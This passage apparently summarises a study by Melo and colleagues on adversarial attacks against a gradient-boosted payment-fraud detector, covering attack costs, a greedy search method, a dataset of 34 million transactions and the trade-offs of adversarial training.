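Recomputing everything exactly would be too slow, because moving a payment in time changes which other payments fall in the same hour or week. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, the researchers looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as payments from one card, they trained a separate model to predict the change. They dropped the columns that this model predicted badly, which reduced the detector's performance only slightly.

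The costs were set after interviews with fraud experts. Changing the network cost 3 points, the location 4, the time up to 18 and the amount up to 26. Replacing the card with a completely different one cost 49. The detector was a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, so the attack used a greedy search instead of signed steps. At each step, the search tried a range of values for every field and kept the single best change.

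The data consisted of about 34 million online transactions from a payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The researchers scored each detector by how much fraud it caught while flagging at most 1% of honest payments. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary detector's score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

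A detector trained with a budget of 30 points, too small to change the card, withstood small attacks better than detectors trained with larger budgets. The test attacks appear to have come from the same greedy search as the training attacks, and the malware results show how much the outcome can depend on the type of attack. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are illustrative.
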